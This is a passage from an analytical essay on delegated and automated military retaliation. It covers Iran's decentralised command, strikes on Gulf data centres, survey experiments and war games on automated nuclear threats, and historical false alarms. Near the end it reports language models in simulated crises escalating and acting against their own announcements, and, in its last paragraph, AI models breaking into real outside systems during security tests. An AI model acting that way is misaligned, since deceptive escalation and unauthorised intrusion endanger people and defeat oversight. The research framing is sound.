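Araghchi sounded less confident in an interview with Al Jazeera that same day. Iranian weapons had hit Oman, and he said, "What happened in Oman was not our choice." He said military units had become isolated and were following "general instructions" they had received in advance. Iran International's *Iran military units acting independently, Foreign Minister says* (2026) also quotes him as saying the government had already told the armed forces to be careful about their targets. If so, leaders could still reach at least some of their forces, or had sent the warning before contact broke down.

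Turkey, a NATO member, said it had intercepted an Iranian ballistic missile near its border on 4 March. The next day Azerbaijan accused Iran of sending drones against an airport. The head of Iran's armed forces denied both attacks. Experts told RFE/RL that scattered units were more likely to launch uncoordinated strikes or make navigation errors, and that this might also explain hits on hotels and shopping malls in the Gulf. Such errors can also happen under central control, and Iranian forces had made a worse one in 2020, when they shot down an airliner. But a mistake that damages a NATO country can widen a war, and leaders who cannot reach the unit responsible may be unable to prevent another mistake.

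### Who could stop the attacks

On 7 March President Masoud Pezeshkian apologised on television to neighbouring countries. He said the armed forces had acted on their own after losing their commanders. An interim council of three men, including Pezeshkian, had taken over Khamenei's role. On 6 March it had told the forces to stop attacking neighbours unless an attack on Iran came from their territory.

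Harisi, in *Iran’s President says forces ordered to stop Gulf attacks*, reports that dozens more attacks hit Gulf countries after the council's decision, including three attempts on a Saudi oilfield on the morning of the speech. Harisi doubts whether the council had the authority to enforce a halt, particularly on the Guards.

Several explanations are possible. The order may not have reached every unit, or some commanders may have ignored three men they had never had to obey before. Others may have decided that the exception applied, since American forces had bases in the region. The council may also have changed its mind. Trump announced that Iran had "surrendered" to its neighbours, and Araghchi complained later that day that the announcement had almost immediately ended the Iranian president's openness to calming the conflict.

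Recall is harder than delegation because every unit has to comply. Suppose all 31 commands could fire on neighbouring countries, and each had a 95% chance of receiving and obeying an order to stop. If those chances were independent, all 31 would stop only about 20% of the time. Even with a 99% chance for each, at least one would go on firing about 27% of the time. Malinovsky had an easier task in Cuba in 1962, because he had to restrain only one general, the telegraph link worked, and Moscow was not being bombed.

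This uncertainty also weakened Iran's coercion. According to Harisi, Tehran hoped that damage in the Gulf would push Trump to end the air strikes. This was compellence, so it depended on a believable assurance that complying would stop the attacks. Gulf governments had repeatedly said that American forces could not use their territory to attack Iran, and Iran hit them anyway. After 7 March they could not tell whether a promise from Iran's president would protect them, so they had less reason to comply. Araghchi had boasted that decentralisation let Iran decide when the war would end, but a week later Iran's president could not visibly end one part of it.

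### Whether delegation was an excuse

The Middle East Forum rejects Pezeshkian's account. It argues that disorganised units would have fired sporadically, whereas Iran fired hundreds of weapons at the Emirates on the first day and hit several other countries within hours. Tehran had also repeatedly threatened before the war to turn any conflict into a regional one. By March it was running short of usable missiles, which gave it a reason to present weakness as restraint. The Forum adds that the Guards had lost more commanders since the war began, so Iran could hardly have regained control in March if it had lacked it in February.

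The first-day figures are good evidence against the claim that the forces simply acted on their own initiative, but weaker evidence against Araghchi's version, in which units followed instructions issued in advance. A government can plan a large salvo centrally, distribute the plan and let local commanders carry it out when war starts. The attacks would then look coordinated even if nobody in Tehran was alive to direct them. The attacks that continued after 6 March also weaken the argument about regaining control, because they leave it doubtful that the politicians had regained it.

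Iranian leaders most likely planned the opening attacks on the Gulf before the war, and local discretion probably mattered more as the fighting went on. A local mistake more plausibly explains why Oman was attacked than why hundreds of weapons were fired at the Emirates. Without Iranian orders or intercepted messages, outsiders cannot tell how much any particular commander decided. It is also unclear whether the first launches came before or after Khamenei's death.

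Iran could use this excuse because it had talked about decentralisation for years. A government that has publicly delegated authority can attack a neighbour, benefit from the attack, and then blame officers it says it could not reach. The neighbour must either punish a government that may be innocent or accept an apology that may be false. Either way, the neighbour does not learn how to avoid the next attack.

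### Data centres as targets

On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, calls this the first use of physical force against public cloud infrastructure. The damage disrupted banking, payments and ride-hailing in the Gulf for more than a day.

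RUSI's analysts think Iran very probably attacked the Emirati sites on purpose. The drones were accurate enough to hit a building that large, and an Iranian news agency later published a list of "legitimate targets" that included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia facilities. The Guards told state media that the attacks were meant to find out how such sites supported enemy forces.

The analysts leave open whether Iran's remaining leaders or a junior commander chose the data centres, and consider the question largely irrelevant to the strategic effects. But it matters a lot for judging delegation. If a local commander chose them, the general instructions were loose enough to let him attack a kind of civilian target that no state had struck before. If the leaders did, the strikes were ordinary wartime orders. The Guards' later explanation doesn't settle this, since an organisation can adopt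 a subordinate's decision after the fact.

Iran then threatened a site built for AI. On 3 April Ebrahim Zolfaghari, a brigadier general in the Guards, published a video with satellite images of the $30 billion Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi, a project of the American company OpenAI. According to Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026), he said Iran would strike the campus if the United States carried out Trump's threat to bomb Iranian power and desalination plants.

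This was deterrence with a clear trigger, but nothing published about it indicates that Iran had delegated or automated the response. The threat was credible because Iran had already shown it was willing to attack a data centre by hitting similar buildings a month earlier. That resembles the gradual approach that Hendrycks and Khoja recommend. Iran was also already at war, so it did not have to risk starting one. A ceasefire took effect within days, so it is hard to tell whether the threat influenced Trump.

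RUSI suggests that Iran wanted to hurt Gulf economies and American companies, disrupt daily life and perhaps learn something about military use of the cloud. Neither the strikes nor the threat was an attempt to slow AI development. Amazon advised its customers to move their work to data centres outside the region. A developer with enough spare computers elsewhere could do the same, so a single strike of this kind might delay an AI project without ending it.

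### Why Khamenei was not safe

The mosaic doctrine had been public for two decades, but it did not prevent the attack by the United States and Israel or Israel's earlier 12-day war against Iran in June 2025. The attackers may not have believed Iran could retaliate without its leaders, or they may have fully expected retaliation and thought they could bear it.

The second possibility alone would defeat any commitment device. Suppose killing an enemy leader is worth 10 units to an attacker, and conventional retaliation would do it 6 units of harm. The attack is worthwhile even if retaliation is certain, so no amount of delegation could deter it. If the retaliation were nuclear and did 200 units of harm, the attacker should hold back if it saw more than a 5% chance of retaliation, so a small chance that the orders are real would be enough to deter it.

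Dividing command can also reduce the damage from retaliation. Colin Clarke, who directs the Soufan Center, told RFE/RL that scattered Iranian units would be harder to find but would not achieve "critical mass". If decentralisation raised the chance of retaliation from 50% to 95% but halved the damage, the expected damage would fall from 50% of the full amount to 47.5%, and an attacker would have slightly less to fear. Iran fired hundreds of missiles in the first two days, and a week later it was firing a few dozen a day, though bombing of its launch sites probably explains much of the drop.

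Nobody has tried to kill Kim since he announced his automatic clause in 2022, but nobody is known to have tried before then either. His nuclear weapons, his defence treaty with Russia and his ability to easily hit Seoul with missiles could each be enough to protect him without the clause. The South Korean government responded to the law by promising to strengthen its own deterrence and warning of an "overwhelming response" to nuclear use. That response does not show whether the government believed a strike would be automatic.

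Iran is therefore one clear counterexample to the idea that publicly delegating retaliation is enough to protect a leader. Delegation may still add some protection, because we can't know what the attackers would have done at other times, or to a more centralised Iran. Comparing Iran with North Korea doesn't help much, since the two countries differ in their weapons, allies and enemies as well as their command arrangements. Measuring how much delegation itself changes what people believe would require describing the same threat to similar people and varying only who, or what, controls the response.

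## Experiments and war games on automated threats

In an experiment of this kind for *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz presented British adults and Members of Parliament (MPs) with a hypothetical nuclear threat, and varied whether Vladimir Putin or a computer would decide to launch. Their 2025 paper, *Out of the Loop*, is an earlier version of the study and includes some figures that the published article omits.

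### The threat over Estonia

The story is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025 with Russia holding much of the country's east, and Putin is still in power. Russia has now invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to defend. Putin publicly threatens that at the first sign of NATO using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia, he will "immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon" at military or civilian targets in Britain and other European countries.

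In the human-controlled version, respondents read that Putin would make the final decision, and that British and American intelligence agencies confirm he has given the order to his military. In the automated version, Putin also announces that artificial intelligence will launch the weapon by itself if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. A computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision, and the intelligence agencies confirm that the system is switched on.

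Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this red line, which measures the threat's credibility. They rated their support for Britain helping to cross it, which measures whether the threat works. They also estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO did not cross the line.

Schwartz and Horowitz consider the scenario neither an especially easy nor an especially hard test. Britain has a treaty obligation to Estonia and its own nuclear weapons, and Putin had made nuclear threats over Ukraine without carrying them out. But Russia has also accepted enormous losses in Ukraine and once built Perimeter, so people may find an automated threat more plausible from Russia than from another country.

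### What the public and MPs answered

The first study, in September 2023, had 800 adult respondents. For the second, in February 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz recruited about 1,060 adults and removed the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a real system might include an override. In October 2024, they gave the second wording to 117 MPs. Each MP read both versions in random order, while each member of the public read only one.

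| Effect of automating the threat | Study 1: 800 adults | Study 2: about 1,060 adults | Study 3: 117 MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Up about 12 points | Up | No significant change (about 39% either way) |
| Willingness to cross the line | Down | No significant change | Down about 9 points |
| Expected chance of accidental use | Up about 13 points | Up | No significant change |

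In the first study, 20% of those who read the automated version strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% of those who read the other version. But in each group, between 42% and 47% supported crossing it. Automation did not significantly change how threatening people found Russia, or their views on military spending and nuclear disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz think any explicit nuclear threat had already pushed those answers close to their limits.

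In their August 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz call the changes of 9 to 13 points "meaningful but modest". They add that large shares of both groups did not change their views.

Making the threat explicit affected MPs more than automating it. *Out of the Loop* reports their answers to a vaguer threat, in which Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft but did not say what he would do if it did. MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3% after the vague threat, 38.5% after the explicit human-controlled one and 39.1% after the automated one. Making the threat explicit also accounted for about two thirds of the total fall in their willingness to cross the line. A government could therefore get much of the deterrent effect from an explicit threat that humans still fully control.

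The vague threat in the experiment clearly named the forbidden acts and left out only the punishment. The finding is therefore not evidence for or against Hendrycks and Khoja's advice to leave the line on AI development vague.

### When mistakes punish compliance

In the first study, automation raised the expected chance of a nuclear strike by about 12 percentage points if NATO crossed the line and by about 13 if it did not. A threat's deterrent effect depends on the difference between those two chances, which did not grow. By the earlier formula, the 13-point rise means that the chance of a strike needed to deter a rival is about 10 points higher. This offsets most of the 12-point rise, so the threat gains less than 2 points.

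Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of accidents could still help the threatener by encouraging the target to back down. Someone weighing the risks would have reason to back down only if doing so would reduce the danger, for example because Russia would then switch the system off. Putin's threat did not include a promise to do so, although respondents may have assumed he would.

Respondents in the first study did become less willing to cross the line, but Schwartz and Horowitz calculate that greater belief in the threat accounts for just over 25% of that change. The rest came from other causes, such as dread of a machine with nuclear weapons.

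### Why MPs backed down without believing the threat more

MPs put the chance of accidental use at 26.3% for the human-controlled threat and 28.2% for the automated one. By their estimates, crossing the line added about 12 points to the risk of a nuclear strike under the human-controlled threat and about 11 under the automated one. They therefore had no more reason to hold back under the automated threat, yet their support for crossing the line was about 9 points lower under it.

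Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. One is that MPs felt less sure of their estimate for the automated threat, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is sensible even if God probably does not exist, because the possible loss from not believing is infinite. Similarly, an MP might accept the limited loss of abandoning Estonia to avoid a possibly unlimited nuclear war.

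The comparison with Pascal fails because it implies that MPs should have backed down in both versions. They already saw a 38.5% chance of nuclear use when Putin was in control, which would have been enough to deter them if they treated nuclear war as an infinite loss. Being unsure of the odds also makes no difference to someone who only compares averages. An MP who is confident that the risk is 39% faces the same average risk as one who thinks it is equally likely to be 9% or 69%.

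The explanation could still hold if MPs, like many people, simply dislike not knowing the odds. But the survey asked for a single percentage, which can't show how confident an MP was in it. Asking for a range would test the idea directly.

The other explanation is that MPs thought they could more easily justify to voters a decision to back down if they could point to an unprecedented automatic system. In a related argument, *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (Johnson 2023) suggests that if the danger comes from something outside the leaders' control, a crisis may become less of a contest of wills, and backing down may do less damage to a leader's reputation. This explanation fits the MPs' answers well because it does not require them to think a strike more likely. It can't fully explain the results, though, because most of the effect on the public in the first study did not come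 from a belief that a strike was more likely either, and members of the public don't have to face voters.

MPs may also have expected a larger attack from a computer. They estimated the chance of "at least one" nuclear weapon being used, but not how many, so an MP could give both threats the same percentage and still expect the computer to keep firing after the first weapon.

Finally, the result could be due to chance. The nine-point gap amounts to about ten or eleven of the 117 MPs. If automation made no difference, a gap that large would appear about 2% of the time. With three independent questions, the chance of at least one such result would be about 6%. That is low enough to take the finding seriously, but I would not treat it as settled until someone repeats the experiment with more legislators.

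### How much the confirmation mattered

In the scenario, intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system existed, so respondents did not have to judge whether Putin was bluffing. A real rival would rarely have that confirmation. If a confirmed system raises the expected chance of a strike by 12 percentage points, a system that the rival thinks is 25% likely to exist should raise it by about 3 points.

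Even after reading confirmation that an automatic nuclear system was running and would respond to NATO missiles, MPs put the chance of a launch at only 39%. Their version did not say that a computer would make the final decision, so some may have assumed that Putin could override the system. Others may have doubted that it would work.

These answers are far from the numbers in the earlier worked example, where a machine raised the chance of a strike from 10% to 95% and a rival had to be only 12% sure that it was real. If the machine raised the chance only to 22%, the rival would have to be about 83% sure. The effect might be larger for a threat that people doubt humans would carry out, because there is more doubt to remove. The experiment can't settle that, because its respondents already took Putin's ordinary threat seriously.

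Schwartz and Horowitz think such a claim would be more believable from some governments than from others. They mention leaders losing a war and autocrats known to distrust their own military, a description that fits Kim Jong Un. Spies and intercepted messages might also help a rival judge the claim. A government caught bluffing would find it harder to persuade anyone next time.

The experiment also did not test pre-delegation. Neither version let military commanders make the decision, so the results do not show whether people would find a general with launch authority more believable than a president, or less believable than a computer.

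### Players who chose to give up control

Surveys measure how people react to someone else's automated threat. War games can show whether people choose to delegate or automate when they are in charge, and what they hope to gain by it.

For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), researchers at RAND ran a war game about a conventional conflict involving both people and autonomous systems. To signal resolve and commitment, players changed how much autonomy their systems had. The speed of those systems then led to unintended escalation.

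The RAND researchers also concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. This can be true even if machines make threats more believable. A machine may be more certain to fire, but sending a crew shows that a government is willing to risk its own people, and killing them would give it a strong reason to fight. The researchers also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially of de-escalation. That would be a serious weakness in an automatic threat, which has to stop when the other side complies.

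*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a much larger series of games, with 580 players in 115 teams. More than half the players were senior professionals, and about 16% had nuclear expertise. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country whose equally strong neighbour had stirred up an uprising in a disputed region. In a second scenario, the neighbour had invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike.

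Some teams learned that the enemy could probably use a cyber weapon to stop them from launching nuclear weapons. Others had a similar weapon to use against the enemy, some had both the weapon and this vulnerability, and the rest had neither.

No team with a vulnerable command system used its nuclear weapons for fear of losing them, although many researchers had expected this. Teams with the vulnerability and no cyber weapon never used nuclear weapons, and many of their players said the vulnerability had made them more cautious. However, many vulnerable teams tried to protect their ability to retaliate by delegating or automating it. One planned to emphasise "dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces". Another let lower-level commanders retaliate for a nuclear attack or a successful cyberattack on the command system, and planned to tell the enemy about this.

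A third team wanted to announce that officers at every nuclear site, including submarines, could retaliate on their own authority if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. Losing a war is a much vaguer trigger than a nuclear explosion, and officers at different sites could easily disagree about whether the war had been lost.

These teams had much the same motive as the builders of Perimeter, but they wanted the enemy to know about the delegation. Schneider and colleagues report that teams saw it as a way to make the enemy less confident in its cyber weapon. The games could not show whether this would work, because no opposing team read or responded to the announcement. The article describes these plans through quotations and does not count them, so it is hard to say how common they were.

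The players' readiness to delegate is better evidence that people think of delegation as a solution than that a president would adopt it. Players lose nothing if their dead hand misfires, and they don't have to worry about a general using his new authority to replace them. Their choices therefore may not contradict Reiter's view that leaders avoid tying their hands.

The war games also suggest how an attempt to sabotage an AI project might go wrong. In the second scenario, 82% of teams that had the cyber weapon and no weakness of their own used it, as did 92% of teams that had both the weapon and a weakness. Just over 30% of the teams that had not received the weapon included it in their plans anyway. Schneider and colleagues conclude that players were overconfident about what it could do. A government might likewise overestimate its ability to disable a rival's data centres, and so be more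 willing to attack them. The rival, fearing a cyberattack, might delegate its retaliation, which would make an attack more dangerous.

### Nuclear crises between language models

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used language models in place of human players. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all released in 2025, played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

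The results led to headlines about "bloodthirsty" AI (Panda and Reddie, 2026, *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*). For the study of threats, the more relevant result is that the models seldom gave way. After a nuclear move, which could be anything from an alert to an attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. After moves at or above battlefield nuclear use, the figure was 18%. When models de-escalated, they only became less aggressive, and none ever chose one of the eight options that involved a concession.

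The few threats that worked came from players that had already shown they would act, which is consistent with Schelling's case for small, repeated punishments. GPT-5.2, by contrast, had a reputation for restraint in games without a deadline. Its statements were credible but usually mild, so its opponents treated escalation as safe.

Payne also argues that high credibility on both sides can speed up a conflict. The evidence is three games in which a model played a copy of itself. Two copies of Claude, which rated each other as highly credible, reached the nuclear level on turn 4 and finished on turn 7. But two copies of GPT-5.2 were also highly credible, and their game lasted 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Two copies of Gemini had low credibility and reached the nuclear level on the first turn. Each pair played only one game, so the differences could easily come from the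 models' general tendencies or the scenarios.

Payne's accident rule is more directly relevant to automatic responses. Occasionally, the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew the change was accidental. This happened at least once in 86% of the games. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning and an expanded nuclear campaign, and the accident rule turned each into a full-scale attack.

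The accidents were so destructive because GPT-5.2 had already moved close to all-out war. An automatic threat has a similar problem if its first response is severe, because a single error then has severe consequences. An error would be easier to apologize for if the system could only disrupt a training run.

However, none of the models could bind itself. Each chose again on every turn and could ignore what it had announced, so Payne tested threats under full leader control, with a model in the leader's place. This also points to a weakness in using a language model as a commitment device. Unlike a fixed rule, the model can reconsider, so a rival could doubt what it would do for the same reason that it doubts a president. GPT-5.2, for example, was restrained in open-ended games but often went to nuclear extremes when it faced defeat at a deadline.

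The models are also not good substitutes for people. At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95% of Payne's games, while human teams used nuclear weapons only 9% of the time in the more intense scenario run by Schneider and colleagues. The games differed in many other ways, but *Human vs. Machine* (2024) makes a closer comparison between 107 national security experts and language models in a fictional crisis involving the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

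### From Estonia to an AI project

None of these surveys or games tested a threat against an AI project. The Estonia scenario is the closest, because it involved an explicit automated threat between nuclear powers, but the British respondents were deciding whether to defend an ally. A government told to stop its most advanced AI research would have to give up something of its own, and might believe its rival would then dominate it.

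Higher stakes would probably make the same increase in credibility less useful. In the earlier example, a rival that valued its finished project at 100 would stop only if it thought a strike was at least 71% likely. If the rival started at the MPs' estimate of 39%, the 12-point increase found among the public would raise its estimate to 51%, and it would still go ahead. The increase would change the rival's decision only if its estimate was already close to 71%.

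The punishment would also be less extreme than a nuclear attack on Britain, even if it were a missile strike on a data centre. The survey is less relevant still to covert sabotage, which leaders may be willing to order themselves.

A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could tell officials that a rival will attack their country's leading AI project if it passes a stated point, and vary whether the rival's leader, a military commander or a computer controls the attack. They could also vary how sure the officials are that the arrangement is real. The researchers should ask the officials whether they would stop the project, and how likely they think an attack would be if they continued and if they stopped, since the threat's effect depends on both. British MPs would be a convenient sample, but American and Chinese officials' answers would matter most, and those officials may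 be much harder to recruit.

Even that experiment would measure only what people expect. The British public and the MPs had no special knowledge of how often such systems fail. Better evidence on failure rates comes from the warning systems and automated weapons that militaries have already used.

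## False alarms and mistaken attacks

Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) report in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that American officers held 147 emergency conferences in the eighteen months to June 1980 about signals that might have been missiles heading for North America. None of the signals came from an attack. Four alarms led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. No alarm ever led to the last stage, a missile attack conference that includes the president.

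Suppose software had replaced those officers. It would have faced about 98 such signals a year. If it had judged each one with 99.9% accuracy, it would have had about a 9% chance each year of mistaking at least one for an attack. Reducing that chance to 1% would have required an error rate of about one in 9,800 signals. This calculation is crude because most of the signals were probably easy to dismiss. The few difficult ones are more useful for judging what people contributed and whether a machine could have done the same.

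### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 3 October 1979 a radar in Oregon detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit and reported it as a submarine-launched missile. The Pentagon woke Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Odom later told Brzezinski that the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

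The alarm of 9 November was more convincing. Data simulating a Soviet attack leaked from a test into the live display at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that ran the warning system. The display showed a mass attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. But officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC) also received some data straight from the satellites and radars, which showed no attack. In *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Jimmy Carter that officers had noticed the mismatch within a minute and had established in less than six minutes that the attack was false.

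A later, less reassuring headline from the National Security Archive says that NORAD concluded an "attack was underway" eight minutes after screens showed 1,400 missiles. Both timings can be right only if different headquarters reached different conclusions. Meanwhile, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without the president on board.

A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarms of June 1980. To check that its lines were working, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the same format as an attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip began turning some of the zeros into twos. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two missiles, then 200, and a few minutes later 2,020. SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines within two minutes, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

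Officers doubted almost at once that this attack was real. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers changed without a sensible pattern, and displays at different command posts showed different attacks. Even so, the officers took 32 minutes to close the threat assessment conference. NORAD then installed a software fix, but three days later the same fault caused another false alarm despite it, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

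Standing orders made the response of 3 June larger than anyone intended. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. At the Pentagon, the duty officer called the threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But Pacific Command's procedure was to prepare its airborne command post for takeoff whenever such a conference was called, and the aircraft took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack.

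The bomber crews could switch off their engines, so these mistakes did little harm. The Soviet reaction was harder to control. After the November alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter of a "tremendous danger". After the June alarms, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might react to an American alert with one of their own. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), an unnamed defence official could only hope that the Soviet Union had equally good safeguards.

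### Petrov's alarm and the Norwegian rocket

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. The computer rated the reliability of the warning as "highest". Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that Soviet radars gave leaders perhaps 15 minutes to decide, and that the satellites were supposed to extend this to about 30.

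Petrov thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new and unreliable, and radar operators told him they had seen nothing. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he says that the warning had passed its 28 or 29 checks suspiciously easily. He reported a malfunction, though he later put the odds that the alarm was real at 50-50. After 23 minutes nothing had exploded, and he knew he was right. Forden and colleagues think that high clouds above a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors.

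Petrov probably did not prevent a nuclear war single-handedly, as the popular version has it. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) says that the computer had already sent the alarm up the chain of command, and that officers there would probably have recognised it as false without him. At worst, Soviet leaders would have issued a preliminary command, which made the forces able to receive a launch order, and then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. The BBC, by contrast, says that retaliation would have been almost certain.

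Podvig describes the procedures in much more detail, which makes his account more convincing. But he relies partly on Yarynich, the former colonel who also supplied much of what outsiders know about Perimeter. Podvig says Petrov's team checked the satellite's picture and saw no missiles, whereas Ryabikhin says the designers had removed the visual channel. In an earlier post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), Podvig concedes that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack.

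A real rocket set off the alarm of 25 January 1995. American and Norwegian scientists had launched it from Norway to study the northern lights. It was much larger than earlier rockets from the site, and Russian radar operators thought it might be a missile from a submarine. Norway had announced the launch, but the warning apparently never reached them. Officers at the radar station worked out that the rocket was heading for Spitsbergen, a Norwegian island in the Arctic, and posed no danger.

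President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) collects conflicting accounts of what happened after the launch. A former CIA official called it the most dangerous moment of the missile age, while Podvig rated the danger three out of ten and doubts that the alarm ever reached Yeltsin. Most accounts say that officers resolved the alarm within minutes, though one Russian newspaper says the crisis lasted half an hour.

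### What an automatic rule would have done

Much of the officers' work was comparing one source with another, which a computer can also do. The table shows how three simple rules for automatic retaliation would probably have handled these alarms and a Soviet training launch that led to a threat assessment conference in March 1980.

| Alarm | Retaliate when the warning system reports an attack | Retaliate when satellites and radars agree | Retaliate after a nuclear explosion |
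|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979, test data | Yes | No | No |
| March 1980, Soviet training launch | Possibly | Possibly | No |
| June 1980, faulty chip | Yes | No | No |
| September 1983, sunlight on clouds | Yes | No | No |
| January 1995, research rocket | Possibly | Possibly | No |

The first rule would have been catastrophic. The second rule avoids the errors that came from inside the warning system, but a second sensor is little help when the missile or rocket is real and its purpose is misread. In 1995 the rocket's course showed that it was not an attack, and a phone call to Norway could have established this too.

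Programmers also could not simply have copied Petrov's reasoning, because they would have needed a general rule, whereas he had to judge only one alarm. A rule to ignore any attack of fewer than 100 missiles, for example, would have screened out the 1983 alarm but not the one in November 1979. It would also have screened out a small strike on the leadership, which is the attack that automatic retaliation is mostly meant to deter.

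The third rule passes every test because it requires proof before a response, as Perimeter did. Anyone threatening to stop a rival's project before it succeeds can't wait for such proof.

### When forces did fire

In each of the nuclear alarms, several people had to agree before anyone could launch a missile. Air defence crews have much less time, and governments often let them fire on their own judgement. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the cruiser shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

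The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded an aircraft that was climbing and sending a civilian identification signal, but crew members told the captain that it was an F-14 fighter descending towards them. The Navy's investigation concluded that stress had led them to fit the data to the attack they expected. The captain of a nearby American frigate had judged the aircraft harmless but did not intervene.

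On 23 March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot air defence battery near the Kuwaiti border destroyed a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The British board of inquiry found that the battery's computer had wrongly classified the jet as a radar-homing missile, so the soldiers believed they were the target. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The jet did not answer the battery's identification signal, probably because the jet's equipment had failed, and the battery lacked the communications equipment that would have connected it to other units.

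A second Patriot battery killed an American Navy pilot on 2 April. According to *Army of None* (2018), by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, the battery's computer displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Headquarters told the crew to ready the launchers but did not order them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired by itself once the launchers were ready, while the people involved thought they still had to decide whether to fire.

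Part of the problem was that friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. According to a 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the first month of the war, while Patriot batteries engaged nine missiles. If the software mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. The review also found that the Army had trained the operators to trust the software.

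On the morning of 8 January 2020, an Iranian air defence unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 minutes after takeoff, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier, and its air defences were expecting retaliation. Iran's civil aviation authority reported that soldiers had moved the unit and failed to realign its radar, which was then off by 107 degrees. The airliner therefore seemed to be approaching from a different direction, and the operator mistook it for a cruise missile.

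The operator tried to contact his command centre, but the message did not get through. He was under orders not to fire without permission, but he fired anyway. A senior commander later said the operator had ten seconds to decide. These details come mostly from Iranian authorities, who had denied responsibility for three days. However, a Canadian government team also found no evidence that the attack was planned.

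These failures would have needed different fixes. Better sensors would not have saved Flight 655, because the crew misread accurate data. A working link to headquarters might have saved Flight 752 and perhaps the Tornado, but probably not the Navy pilot, because headquarters also believed the false missile was real.

Lost communications are especially troubling for delegated threats. If an officer gains the power to attack when communications fail, as Iran's provincial commanders do, he gains it when he knows least about what is happening.

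### Trusting the machine too much, or too little

The Patriot crews' deference is an example of automation bias, which Michael Horowitz warned about when he criticised the American dead hand. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants tried to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer.

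People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the people who knew most. The difficulty of the task and how good the adviser was said to be also affected the results. If soldiers behave similarly, a short training course might make officers worse at checking an automated system than they would be with no training. But the participants were ordinary adults identifying pictures, and they faced no consequences for mistakes.

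Making the software better at reasoning does not necessarily solve the problem. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that several of its AI models had broken into real outside systems during security tests, after discounting evidence that those systems were real.

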